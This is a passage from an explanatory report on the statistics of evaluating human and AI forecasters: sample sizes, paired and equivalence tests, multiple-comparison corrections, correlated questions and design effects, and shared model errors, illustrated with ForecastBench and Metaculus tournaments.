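Tests of human forecasters have also had few events to score. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Simple algorithms did well on these questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly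 to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the results gave no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

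## How many resolved questions a comparison needs

The two forecasters in the earlier example, who say 70% and 60% when events have a true chance of 70%, have expected Brier scores that differ by only 0.01. An evaluator who can see only their forecasts and the outcomes may need hundreds of questions to tell which is better, or thousands if the two answered different questions. The formulas in this section assume that the questions are independent. When outcomes are correlated, a test needs more questions than the formulas give.

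### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Their scores on each question (0.09 or 0.49 for the first forecaster, 0.16 or 0.36 for the second) have standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.09. If they answered different questions, chance would affect their scores independently, so the variance of the difference would be 0.034 + 0.008 = 0.042 per question.

If the two forecasters answered the same questions, they share much of the luck in their scores, because an event that doesn't happen gives both a bad score. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes the shared part. The first forecaster is ahead by 0.07 when the event happens and behind by 0.13 when it doesn't. The variance of that difference is 0.0084, a fifth of what it would be if they had answered different questions.

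If the differences on $n$ questions have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of that average.

People often compare the forecasters' separate intervals instead, which can hide a clear result. Karger and colleagues reported an interval of 0.076 to 0.116 for superforecasters' Brier score in 2024 and one of 0.101 to 0.141 for the general public's. The intervals overlap, and if the two groups had answered different questions, the gap of 0.025 would have been only 1.7 standard errors. But they had answered the same ones, and the paired test gave a p-value below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the forecasters were really equal.)

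### The formula

For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that large, the measured gap will fall short about half the time. To succeed in 80% of tests, the usual target, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so the number of questions needed is

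$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\text{variance of the differences}}{\text{gap}^2}.$$

For the forecasters who say 70% and 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.0084/0.01², or about 660 questions. If they answered different questions, each would need about 3,300. Halving the gap always quadruples the number. Miller recommended in 2024 that people testing language models do a calculation like this before they start, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026).

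### Beating a market price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did the calculation for Foresight Arena, their test of AI forecasters on questions from Polymarket. Write $b$ for the market price, $p$ for the forecast, $q$ for the true chance and $x$ for the outcome. The forecaster's Alpha Score, or advantage, on one question is

$$(b-x)^2 - (p-x)^2 = b^2 - p^2 - 2x(b-p).$$

Only the last term depends on the outcome, and $x$ has a variance of $q(1-q)$, so the advantage has a variance of

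$$4q(1-q)(b-p)^2.$$

The noise therefore comes from disagreement with the market, and is greatest when the event has an even chance of happening. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even-chance events and a forecaster who is always 15 percentage points away from the market price, which gives a variance of 0.0225. They also use a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the forecaster is better and lowers the multiplier from 7.85 to about 6.18.

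| True edge over the market (Brier score) | Questions, one-sided test | Questions, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 71 |
| 0.02 | about 350 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 | about 1,800 |
| 0.008 | about 2,200 | about 2,800 |
| 0.003 | about 15,500 | about 19,600 |

An edge of 0.02 is hard to achieve. A forecaster who differs from the market price by 15 percentage points on every question, and whose probability is exactly right each time, has an expected edge of 0.15², or 0.0225.

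Nechepurenko and Shuvalov haven't yet published results from real forecasters. The agents in their paper are simulated, although they carry the names of real models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Three of these agents based their forecasts on the simulation's true probabilities. All three beat the simulated market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 questions, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

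The simulation also shows how much the number of questions needed depends on the assumed variance. The best agent's edge was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. This standard error implies that the agent typically disagreed with the market by about 7 points, rather than the assumed 15. Detecting its edge would therefore take about 1,200 questions instead of 5,800. Evaluators should estimate the variance from real score differences as soon as they have some.

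Scoring only the questions on which the forecaster clearly disagrees with the market makes little difference, because a question on which the forecaster repeats the price adds almost nothing to the evidence. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest this filter and say that it would shrink the standard error. By their own formula, the standard error grows, since larger disagreements mean more variance. The average edge also grows, and the two effects nearly cancel. To get stronger evidence, the evaluator needs more questions on which the forecaster and the market clearly disagree.

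### What 99 questions can show

In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pro Forecasters answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus reported an average head-to-head score of −1.25 for the bots, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

That interval is enough to work out what the test could have found. It extends 3.62 points on each side, and with 99 questions the multiplier is 1.98 instead of 1.96, so the standard error is 1.82. The smallest gap the test could reliably find is 2.80 times that, or about 5 points. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{99}$ gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 would therefore take

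$$7.85 \times \frac{18.15^2}{1.25^2} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ questions}.$$

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, this would take nearly six years.

Waiting for enough questions to resolve to detect a gap of 1.25 points may not be worthwhile, because a gap that small is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.8% instead of 60%, which few users would notice. A gap of 5 points is like giving it 63% instead of 60%.

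### Finding no difference is not finding equality

Metaculus points out that its result shouldn't be confused with a tie, which is an easy mistake to make. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described several AI systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters because tests for a difference gave p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. That description is accurate, but a test with fewer questions is more likely to produce it. If the bots had been 10 points worse than the Pro Forecasters and the tournament had asked only ten questions, the result would have been "indistinguishable" more than half the time.

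Dominus estimated that the top AI system in that comparison, from Cassi AI, beat the market price by 0.022 on ForecastBench's market questions, and that superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017. The two estimates come from different questions, and their intervals imply that the 0.005 gap between them has a standard error of about 0.012. The comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.035 or more, which is larger than either forecaster's lead over the market.

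To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator can use an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing any outcomes, choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference.
2. Test whether the data rule out that the first forecaster is worse by the margin or more.
3. Test whether they also rule out that the first forecaster is better by the margin or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

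This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The level is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side. For the spring tournament, the interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the interval, because passing with a margin picked afterwards is not evidence of anything.

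If the teams were exactly equal, an evaluator would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within a margin of 2 points, assuming the same spread of scores as in the spring tournament. If the bots were really 1.25 points worse, the evaluator would need about 3,600 questions, because the test would have to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from one of 2.

A large enough test can show that two forecasters are different but also equivalent. With 5,000 questions and the same average gap of 1.25, the 90% interval would run from about −1.7 to −0.8. The Pro Forecasters would be better, but by an amount the evaluator had already decided to ignore. A buyer who wants to replace human forecasters with a cheaper bot only needs the test in step 2, since it wouldn't matter if the bot were better.

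### Testing many forecasters at once

If a forecaster does not differ from the market, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 1 of 20 comparisons on average. An evaluator who compares 20 such forecasters with the market has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

Metaculus had this problem when it surveyed bot makers about how their bots worked and tested 33 features against tournament performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about 1.7, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Metaculus still expects some of the findings to hold, since choice of model also mattered in its earlier analyses.

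The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but with hundreds of tests it misses most real differences. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. This is the average share of false alarms among the results that the evaluator declares significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/$m$, the second with 2 × 5%/$m$ and so on, where $m$ is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one that is below its limit:

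| p-value | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Accepted? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Without correction, four of these results would count as significant. With Bonferroni's, only the first would.

Dominus applied the procedure to 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. It found 442 worse than the market price and none better. Before correction, two had looked better, about as many as chance would produce among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse.

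The two were Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi AI's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard, a ranking based largely on the same outcomes.

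The finding that no entry was better than the market is also a finding of no difference. If only one entry had beaten the market, with a standard error like that of Cassi AI's system, it would have needed a measured lead of about 0.033 to remain statistically significant after the correction.

### Why the top of a leaderboard is overrated

Suppose 100 equally good forecasters take a test in which each one's average score has a standard error of 0.01. The best scorer will typically appear 0.025 better than average by luck alone. If the forecasters' true skill also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck and will probably disappear on new questions.

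The top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The scores of ten equally skilled bots with independent errors of that size would typically span 6 or 7 points, so the order of the top ten is very weak evidence of which bots are more skilled.

The remedy is to choose the best forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus did this when it picked its bot team, choosing the ten bots that scored best on questions the Pro Forecasters hadn't answered. Luck on those questions therefore couldn't raise the team's score on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

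### How soon a ranking settles down

An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on luck by resampling the data. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a contest in which people forecast the German share index DAX, temperature and wind. The researchers drew forecast dates at random from those in the contest, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this many times. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of the repetitions and the runner-up in 31.8%. Different weeks could easily have produced a different winner, although the leaders stayed near the top and the researchers found the results reassuring overall.

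ForecastBench keeps new models off its main leaderboard for 50 days because, according to Bastani and colleagues, it takes about 50 days of forecasts to estimate performance reliably. The code for the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench Stability Analysis* shows how they tested this. It ranks models with at least 100 or 180 days of activity using only the forecasts from their first few days, then adds a day at a time and compares each early ranking with the one from the complete record.

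For market questions, Dominus reports that the correlation between the early and complete rankings levelled off at about 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days, so the early ranking separates good models from bad ones fairly well. But about 30% of the models in its top quarter were not in the top quarter of the complete ranking.

Even this is probably too favourable, because the complete record includes the early forecasts. If all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, scores from the first half of a record would still correlate at about 0.71 with scores from the whole. Comparing the first 50 days with only the later days would avoid the overlap.

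ForecastBench also has a preliminary leaderboard, which a system can enter once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. If two systems typically differ by 15 points on even-chance questions, 225 questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.028, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between the best model and superforecasters in autumn 2025.

### When the usual intervals fail

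The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent differences is approximately normal. The approximation can be poor when there are few questions or when a handful of them dominate the total. Qiu cites 2025 work by Bowyer and colleagues, who found such intervals unreliable for language-model tests with a few hundred items or fewer. Most comparisons of AI forecasters with humans use about that many questions.

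The intervals can be badly wrong when events are rare. Suppose again that each event has a true chance of 1%, and that none of 50 events happens. On every question, the forecaster who says 0.1% then scores exactly 0.000099 better than the one who correctly says 1%. The standard deviation of these differences is zero, so the confidence interval has no width and implies complete certainty that the wrong forecaster is better. Redrawing the questions at random doesn't help, because they all have the same difference.

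In such cases the evaluator can simulate the test instead. The evaluator assumes that one forecaster's probabilities are correct, generates outcomes from them thousands of times, and counts how often the score difference is at least as large as the real one, then repeats this with the other forecaster's probabilities. In the example, a run of 50 questions without an event would be common in both simulations, so the result doesn't establish which forecaster is better.

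Sometimes it is more honest to give no interval. Metaculus didn't report one for the 21 continuous numeric questions in its spring comparison because there were so few and the scores failed a normality check.

Counting who did better on each question prevents one extreme score from dominating the comparison, but it rewards exaggeration. If events have a true chance of 70%, someone who says 90% beats someone who says 70% on 70% of the questions, despite having a worse expected score. The Pro Forecasters outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, which would be a significant majority. But many of the bots' wins in the spring tournament were by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly even.

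### Checking a record as it grows

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so anyone can keep checking until a difference becomes significant. Repeated checking makes false alarms much more common. If two forecasters are equally good and an evaluator runs five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, there is a 14% chance that at least one is significant. With 20 tests, the chance is about 25%, and it keeps rising as more are added.

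One solution is to fix the number of questions in advance and test once. Another is to plan several checks and use a stricter threshold for each. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

A third method allows any number of checks. Start with 1, and after each question multiply by the probability that forecaster A gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that forecaster B gave to it. If B's probabilities are correct, the expected multiplier is

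$$p_B \cdot \frac{p_A}{p_B} + (1-p_B)\cdot\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B} = 1,$$

so the running product has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks. The logarithm of the product is A's total advantage in logarithmic score, so a product of 20 is the same as a total of 300 points on Metaculus' head-to-head scale. The Pro Forecasters' total in spring 2026 was about 124 points, which is a product of only 3.4.

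If they kept gaining 1.25 points per question, they would reach 300 after about 240 questions, far fewer than 1,700. But reaching 300 would show only that the bots' probabilities were not exactly right. Showing that the Pro Forecasters were better is much harder. Some confidence intervals for the average score difference also remain valid at every check, but they are wider than ordinary ones.

A long record also has to come from a single forecaster. Metaculus lets outside developers change their bots during a season, so a long record may average several systems. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect Foresight Arena to complete 200 rounds within a year, or about 1,400 questions. By their calculation, that is enough to detect an edge of 0.01, provided that the developer doesn't change the system during that year.

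## Allowing for correlated outcomes

Foresight Arena's 1,400 questions a year would be enough to detect an edge of 0.01 only if they were independent. If one election decides a hundred of them, those hundred may provide little more information than a single question. Weather forecasters have the same problem with neighbouring stations and successive days, and most of the methods in this section come from them or from survey statisticians.

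### Correlated scores matter more than correlated events

The sample-size formulas require the differences between two forecasters' scores, not the events themselves, to be independent across questions. If forecasters A and B give an event probabilities $a$ and $b$, its outcome $x$ affects the difference between their Brier scores only through the term $-2x(a-b)$. With the forecasts held fixed, the score differences on two questions therefore have the same correlation as the outcomes, except that the sign is reversed if A's forecast is higher than B's on one question and lower on the other.

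Suppose 40 questions all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, and forecaster B gives each a probability of 50%. If forecaster A gives all 40 a probability of 60%, the ceasefire's outcome determines whether A scores better or worse than B across the set. If A instead gives 60% on half of them and 40% on the other half, A's gains and losses relative to B largely cancel, even though the outcomes are just as correlated.

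Moninger's *Contingency table statistical significance* describes a comparison of weather models in which each model's scores were strongly correlated over time, presumably because all the models do worse in weeks that are hard to forecast. The differences between the models' scores were not strongly correlated over time, so testing them needed no correction.

*Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* (Jarman and Smith, 2018) shows by example that correlated outcomes are neither necessary nor sufficient for correlated scores. In a series where each value stays close to the previous one, the outcomes were correlated but the scores were not. By contrast, the scores were correlated in a series from the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences, even though the outcomes had no linear correlation. Similarly, if a language model is much better than its rival at forecasting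 court cases, the score differences on those cases would tend to have the same sign, even if the cases are unrelated.

So the evaluator has to look at the score differences. Knowing the usual sources of dependence still helps the evaluator decide which questions to group.

The most obvious source of correlation is a shared cause, such as the diplomacy behind the 121 questions about the Gaza war in Bosse and colleagues' set. Near-duplicates are an extreme case, for example when a benchmark includes two prediction platforms' questions about the same election.

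Asking about the same data series at several dates, as ForecastBench does with its eight closing dates, also makes the outcomes dependent. If a share price moves at random and is up after 30 days, there is a 70% chance that it is also up after 90 days. The correlation between those two outcomes is about 0.39.

Finally, the same events can affect all questions from the same period. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects virtually every question about the real world.

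### Effective sample size

Suppose that the questions fall into groups of $m$, that score differences in the same group have a correlation of $r$, and that different groups are independent. If each difference has a variance of $s^2$, the total for one group has a variance of

$$ms^2 + m(m-1)rs^2 = ms^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the questions were independent. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information.

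With 500 questions in 25 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, so the effective sample size is 500/4.8, or about 104. A confidence interval that ignores the grouping needs to be widened by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 4.8.

An evaluator who wants more evidence needs more groups, because adding questions to existing groups soon stops helping:

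| Questions | Groups | Questions per group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 20 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 208 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

However many questions they contain, 25 groups with this correlation can never be worth more than 25/0.2 = 125 independent questions.

A weak correlation across the whole test can reduce the effective sample size as much as a strong one within small groups. If every pair of the 500 score differences has a correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, the design effect is 6 and the effective sample size is about 83.

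ForecastBench's share-price questions show how this might arise. Each round should have about 50 of them, all asking whether a price will be higher on some later date. Suppose that the returns of any two shares have a correlation of 0.3, which makes the correlation between their yes-or-no outcomes about 0.19. If one model says 55% for every share and another says 50%, the design effect is about 10.5. The 50 questions are then worth about five, because they mostly test whether the stock market as a whole went up. (Two models that disagree about individual shares in both directions would lose much less.)

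### What weather services do

The results from a thousand stations on one day are far from independent. For his comparisons, Moninger used a permutation method that the meteorologist Thomas Hamill published in 1999. If two models are equally good, swapping their results for a given day makes no difference on average. The evaluator flips a coin for each day, swaps the models' results for every station if it lands heads, and recalculates the overall difference. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times to find how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. Swapping whole days keeps each day's stations together, so the test allows for the correlation between them.

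This doesn't deal with correlation from one day to the next. If that correlation is $r$ and fades steadily with time, a long run of $n$ days is worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. According to Jarman and Smith, Wilks showed in 2010 that ignoring such dependence makes evaluators overconfident about skill measured with the Brier score, and proposed corrections based on the effective sample size. The loss is greater for accurate forecasts and for rare events, which is bad news for anyone testing a good forecaster on disasters.

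To check for correlation without a formula, Jarman and Smith recommend shuffling the scores and seeing whether averages over short stretches become less variable. They tried this on 128 forecasts of the Lorenz equations, a well-known chaotic system. Averages of 16 consecutive scores had a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.05 after shuffling, so 16 consecutive scores were worth about five independent ones. The formula gives about six, using the measured correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring scores. The two estimates are about as close as could be expected with only eight averages in each comparison. An evaluator of language models could do the same check with score differences sorted by date.

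A block bootstrap turns this idea into a confidence interval. The evaluator randomly draws blocks of consecutive days rather than single days, joins them until the new record is as long as the original, and calculates the average difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. The blocks have to be long enough for most of the dependence to fade within them, but short enough to leave many blocks. *Testing the tests* (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018) found that block bootstraps handle dependence over time well but need large samples to be accurate. A year of leaderboard results contains only six two-month blocks.

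*Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) derives variance formulas that don't require resampling. In its simulations and an application to macroeconomic forecasts, the usual variance estimates, which ignore serial correlation, were too small.

### The cluster bootstrap and its failure with few groups

Questions about the news rarely form a tidy daily series, so it is often more natural to group them by cause. The cluster bootstrap resamples these groups:

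1. Before looking at the scores, put questions that could depend on the same news into one group.
2. Calculate the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question.
3. Draw groups at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test. Include every question from each group drawn.
4. Average the differences.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

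The method needs no estimate of $r$, because questions from the same group always stay together. But it estimates how much groups vary from only the groups in the test. With two equal groups, a quarter of the draws contain only the first group and a quarter contain only the second, so the interval runs from one group's average to the other's. It contains the true difference only if one average is too high and the other too low, which happens about half the time. With one group, every draw is identical and the interval has no width.

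Qiu measured this failure on two tests of language models. They aren't forecasting tests, but their questions have known sources. One consists of school mathematics problems that reuse the same templates with different names and numbers, and the other of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu repeatedly drew problems from a limited number of sources and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set:

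| Test | Sources | Intervals containing the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 100 problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| Programming, 40 tasks | 8 projects | 91% |
| | 4 projects | 82% |
| | 2 projects | 53% |
| | 1 project | 0% |

The last two rows almost exactly match the prediction from the argument about one and two groups. In mathematics, the bootstrap still did better than ignoring the sources. With ten templates, intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the full score only 51% of the time. In programming with a single project, the bootstrap did much worse than ignoring the sources, which still produced intervals that contained the full score 83% of the time.

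If a test has few groups, the evaluator can estimate $r$ from earlier results. Qiu did this and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. On tests concentrated in few sources, the widened intervals contained the full score 93% to 98% of the time in mathematics and 94% to 95% in programming, even with a single project. The correlation was 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only 0.037 for the programming projects, so a value from one test would have been useless for the other. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the corrected intervals contained the full score as little as 76% of the time.

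ForecastBench's past rounds could supply estimates of $r$ for its conflict or share-price questions. The evaluator would need a separate estimate for each pair of forecasters, or at least a cautious one, because $r$ depends on how the two disagree. Nobody has past results for the groups of questions that a new war or pandemic will create.

A simpler method is to average the differences within each group and treat each average as one observation. With five groups, a 95% interval then extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, and with two groups it extends 12.7. An interval that wide is often not useful, but it accurately reflects how little evidence two groups provide.

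### Betting on the election

Correlation also gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest, even under a strictly proper score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers questions about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election.

Suppose the election is a coin toss and decides 100 questions. Each event has a 90% chance if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second one does. An honest forecaster averages the two cases and says 50% every time. Another forecaster bets on the first candidate and says 90% every time. These are their average Brier scores:

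| | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster who bets | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Betting makes a forecaster's expected score much worse, as it must under a proper score, but the forecaster still finishes first half the time. If a third forecaster bets on the second candidate, one of the two who bet will almost certainly finish first and the honest forecaster will almost certainly finish second.

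If the first candidate wins, the gambler leads the honest forecaster by 0.16. The usual test, which treats the questions as independent, gives a standard error of 0.024, so a lead of nearly seven standard errors would look like strong evidence of skill. But the outcomes have a correlation of 0.64, so the 100 questions provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and adding more questions that depend on the election would hardly change that.

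In the original example, which uses probabilities of two thirds and one third and a logarithmic score, the honest forecaster also never has the best expected score once the hidden event has happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning. They think it is unclear whether language models do the same, because models are not very consistent from one question to the next. But a model can benefit from overconfidence without having a strategy. If developers enter 50 systems and some happen to be overconfident about the election in each direction, one of those will probably rank first.

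### A run of misses about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a real example of this problem. One forecast gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026. In late August, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

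Other groups had also expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median panel member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% a year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. But all three forecasts are about the same event, so they should not be counted as three separate surprises.

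Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many more misses. These are some of them. The first two forecasts are Todd's own, and both were higher than most people's:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
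| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Suppose each of the five forecasts was a correct median, so that the outcome was equally likely to be higher or lower. The chance that all five would be too low is 1 in 32 if the errors were independent, 1 in 6 if they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, and 1 in 2 if one cause pushed all five outcomes in the same direction.

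Todd's explanation suggests that the errors had a shared cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast values halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. An honest forecaster who considers two trends equally likely will do the same, and nearly all the forecasts will then miss in the same direction, whichever trend turns out to be right.

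The same reasoning applies to the forecast of 5%. If the event happens, the evidence favours a rival forecast of 30% by 6 to 1. If ten independent events each had these two forecasts and all ten happened, the evidence would favour the rival by about 60 million to 1. If a single breakthrough caused all ten, the evidence would still favour the rival by only 6 to 1.

That doesn't excuse the forecasters completely. The size of a miss is also evidence, and FrontierMath was nearly solved more than three years before Todd expected. More importantly, the misses that Alexander describes have gone the same way every year. A good forecaster whose forecast was too low in 2024 should raise the next one until it is about equally likely to be too high or too low. Several low forecasts for separate years, each made after the previous miss was known, are therefore much stronger evidence than many low forecasts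 for one year. If the medians were right, three such years in a row would have a 1 in 8 chance, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

In Todd's record, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. The shared cause therefore seems to be faster growth in what AI can do, so someone correcting forecasts for it should not automatically raise every forecast that mentions AI.

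### Weights and separate periods

An evaluator can limit the influence of a large group by giving each of its questions less weight. Take the 1,499 questions of Bosse and colleagues, and suppose that the 121 about Gaza diplomacy have a correlation of 0.2 while all the others are independent. With equal weights, the effective sample size is only about 510, because one group that makes up 8% of the questions contributes most of the noise. Giving each Gaza question a weight of 1/25 raises it to about 1,380. (The 25 is the group's design effect, $1 + 120 \times 0.2$.)

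The drawback is that the group now counts as much as about five ordinary questions, so the score hardly reflects skill at forecasting that war. Readers who care about the war need a separate score for it. The evaluator also has to set the weights before knowing the outcomes, because weights set afterward could be chosen to make a particular forecaster win.

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus weighted some questions to counteract possible correlation. Removing the weights left the same bots in the top ten and swapped only the eighth and tenth. The weights did not apply to the 99 questions that the Pro Forecasters also answered, which all counted equally. If those questions had a design effect of 1.5, the interval for the bots' average score would widen from [−4.87, 2.37] to about [−5.7, 3.2]. The real design effect may be smaller because Metaculus chose the Pro questions at random from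 each week's list, and a group of six related questions would therefore contribute only about two.

If the whole test depends on one event, weights can't help, and the evaluator needs results from separate periods. Paleka, Goel and colleagues stress that the forecasts must also be made on different dates. Questions that resolve in 2025 and 2026 belong to the same period if the forecaster answered all of them in September 2024, since both sets depend on the same election.

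Testing forecasters over separate periods makes gambling less attractive. In the election example, a gambler has to guess right more than three quarters of the time to beat the honest forecaster overall. Over three elections, the gambler must guess all three correctly, which has a 1 in 8 chance. But if 20 gamblers enter and guess independently, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster is 93%, so the correction for testing many forecasters is still needed.

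Results from separate periods can also be used for a test that is valid however strongly questions within a period are correlated. According to Wilson, the Pro Forecasters have scored higher than the bot team in all six seasons in which they competed, from the third quarter of 2024 to summer 2026. If the teams had been equally good and the seasons independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. Because the bot team changed every season and improved a great deal, this is evidence about the two years as a whole and doesn't show how the 2026 bots compare.

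Readers can't judge an interval without knowing how the evaluator grouped the questions. A leaderboard could list the number of groups and the size of the largest beside the number of questions. The evaluator could also recalculate the interval with broader groups, for example by country instead of by conflict. If the interval gets much wider, the narrower groups were probably not independent.

### When models make the same mistakes

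Different models can also make the same errors. This is a separate problem from correlation between questions, which reduces the evidence about a forecaster. When models share errors, their agreement on a forecast adds little support for it, and averaging their forecasts gains little. But shared errors can make two models easier to compare, because they cancel out of the difference between the models' scores.

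In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. Applying the design effect to models instead of questions gives $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.77)$, so three such models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

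But much of the 0.77 correlation could come from the outcomes themselves, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, even if 70% was exactly right. If two forecasters picked independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, although they shared no information or bias. Correlating the differences between the models' forecasts and a market price would be a better test, because it doesn't use the outcomes.

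Spiro's evidence of a shared bias is stronger. All three models' probabilities were on average 7 to 14 percentage points too high, and with 568 questions, chance is an unlikely explanation unless the outcomes were strongly correlated. The models are old, and some of the outcomes were probably in their training data.

Comparisons between models can also be correlated when they use the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot with more reasoning won every time. If the pairs were independent and reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Metaculus cautions that the pairs weren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. If longer reasoning happened to help on a few questions, the bots with more reasoning would have benefited in all eight pairs.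 If score differences were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two pairs, eight wins for the bots with more reasoning would happen by chance 11% of the time.

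## Testing the claim that AI matches the best human forecasters

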